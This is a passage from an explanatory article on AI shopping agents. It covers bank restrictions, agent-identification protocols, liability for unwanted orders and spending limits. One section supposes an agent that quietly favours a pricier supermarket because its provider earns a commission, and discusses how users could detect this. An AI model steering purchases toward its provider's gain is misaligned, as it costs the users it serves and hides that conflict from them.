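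The banks took different approaches. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, ruled out letting outside agents, including Meta's Muse, act inside customer accounts. Wells Fargo's new terms let customers use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who would be liable for their payments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account.

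There is a good security reason for refusing shared passwords: the bank's systems treat an agent that logs in as the customer as if it were the customer. The agent therefore has all the customer's permissions, leaves no separate record, and would not be subject to any of the limits in the table. Many banks still let approved services read balances and transactions but not move money, which would be enough for an agent that only tracks the couple's spending.

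The banks also have a commercial reason to block outside agents, because an agent could move idle cash to wherever it earns the most. National Law Review cites typical rates of about 0.1 per cent on checking accounts and 3.3 to 5 per cent on the alternatives. At those rates, $5,000 earns $5 a year in checking and at least $165 elsewhere. By one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping service, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The security argument holds whatever the banks' motives, but it is a better argument for a controlled connection with limits than for a permanent ban on payments by outside agents.

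Meta's response is a planned protocol called Poppy, which would signal to companies that a personal agent is acting for a customer. That would help a bank tell the agent from the customer, but the bank would still need to know what the customer had authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

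The bank restrictions mainly concern agents that log in to accounts. A grocery agent that pays with a card token doesn't need the couple's banking password and shouldn't have it.

### When the agent's provider profits from the choice

An agent can respect every limit and still choose badly because its provider gains from the choice. Suppose two approved supermarkets offer equivalent baskets, one for $104 and the other for $112, and the more expensive one pays the provider a 3 per cent commission. If the agent always picks the $112 basket, the couple pay an extra $8 a week and the provider earns $3.36. Over a year, the couple pay an extra $416 and the provider earns about $175. Both baskets are under $120, so no check on the payment would reveal the problem.

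A human agent, such as a client's buyer, generally owes the client a duty of loyalty. The buyer must put the client's interests first and can't secretly take a commission from the seller. It is less clear when a company that supplies an AI shopping agent owes its users the same duty, and the company may try to exclude that duty in its terms of service.

AP2 lets shops send the agent special offers and suggestions for more expensive or additional products, which the agent should show to the user. A user who is present can see that the shop is promoting something, but if the user is absent, only the agent sees the suggestion. According to Mastercard's merchant guide, ChatGPT ranks products by the quality of the shop's information rather than by paid advertising, but a provider could change such a policy while a standing permission is in force.

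Banks have the same conflict of interest when they offer their own agents. A bank's assistant may be safer to connect to an account than an outside one, but the bank has less reason to let it recommend moving savings to a competitor.

To detect this, the couple would need to know what the agent rejected as well as what it bought. For each order, the provider could disclose any commission and save the prices of the main alternatives. The couple could also have a separate price-comparison service check a few baskets a month. A second agent from the same provider would be a poor choice because it might favour the same shops.

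### Who pays for an order nobody wanted

Suppose the agent spends $90 on whey powder from an approved shop. The order is within every limit, but the couple never wanted it. In most cases they will bear the loss unless they can return the powder.

The shop delivered what the agent ordered and holds a signed mandate to prove that the agent had permission. The couple may still have an ordinary right to return the goods. UK shoppers, for example, can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. That right might cover an unopened tub of powder, but it excludes food that spoils quickly, so it wouldn't cover 10 litres of fresh milk.

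The bank will probably regard the payment as authorised. Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. How that wording applies to software is unsettled, and National Law Review reports that regulators think the law may need clarifying. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat everything an agent does with the customer's access as authorised. US law doesn't let a bank remove Regulation E rights by contract, so such terms alone can't settle whether a payment was authorised. A couple who withdraw an agent's permission should still tell the bank as well as the agent, and record when they did.

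The provider's responsibility depends on its contract, on consumer law and on why the agent made the mistake. AP2 and Verifiable Intent supply evidence but leave liability to the payment networks and the law. Eligible American Express cardholders have more certainty, because the company's Agent Purchase Protection covers losses from registered agents' errors, according to Mastercard's merchant guide. Whether buying whey powder counts as an error would depend on the programme's terms and on what the couple had told the agent.

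If the agent bought the powder from a shop that wasn't on the couple's list, or after the permission expired, they could use the signed mandate to show that the order should have failed and ask why the shop or wallet accepted it. If the order was within the limits, the mandate would help the shop and the bank instead.

The couple should therefore set each limit according to what they can afford to lose, not only what they expect to spend. With a $300 monthly limit and a review at the end of each month, the agent could waste $300 before anyone checked. If that is too much, they could lower the limit to $150, or review the orders every fortnight and renew the permission only after each review.
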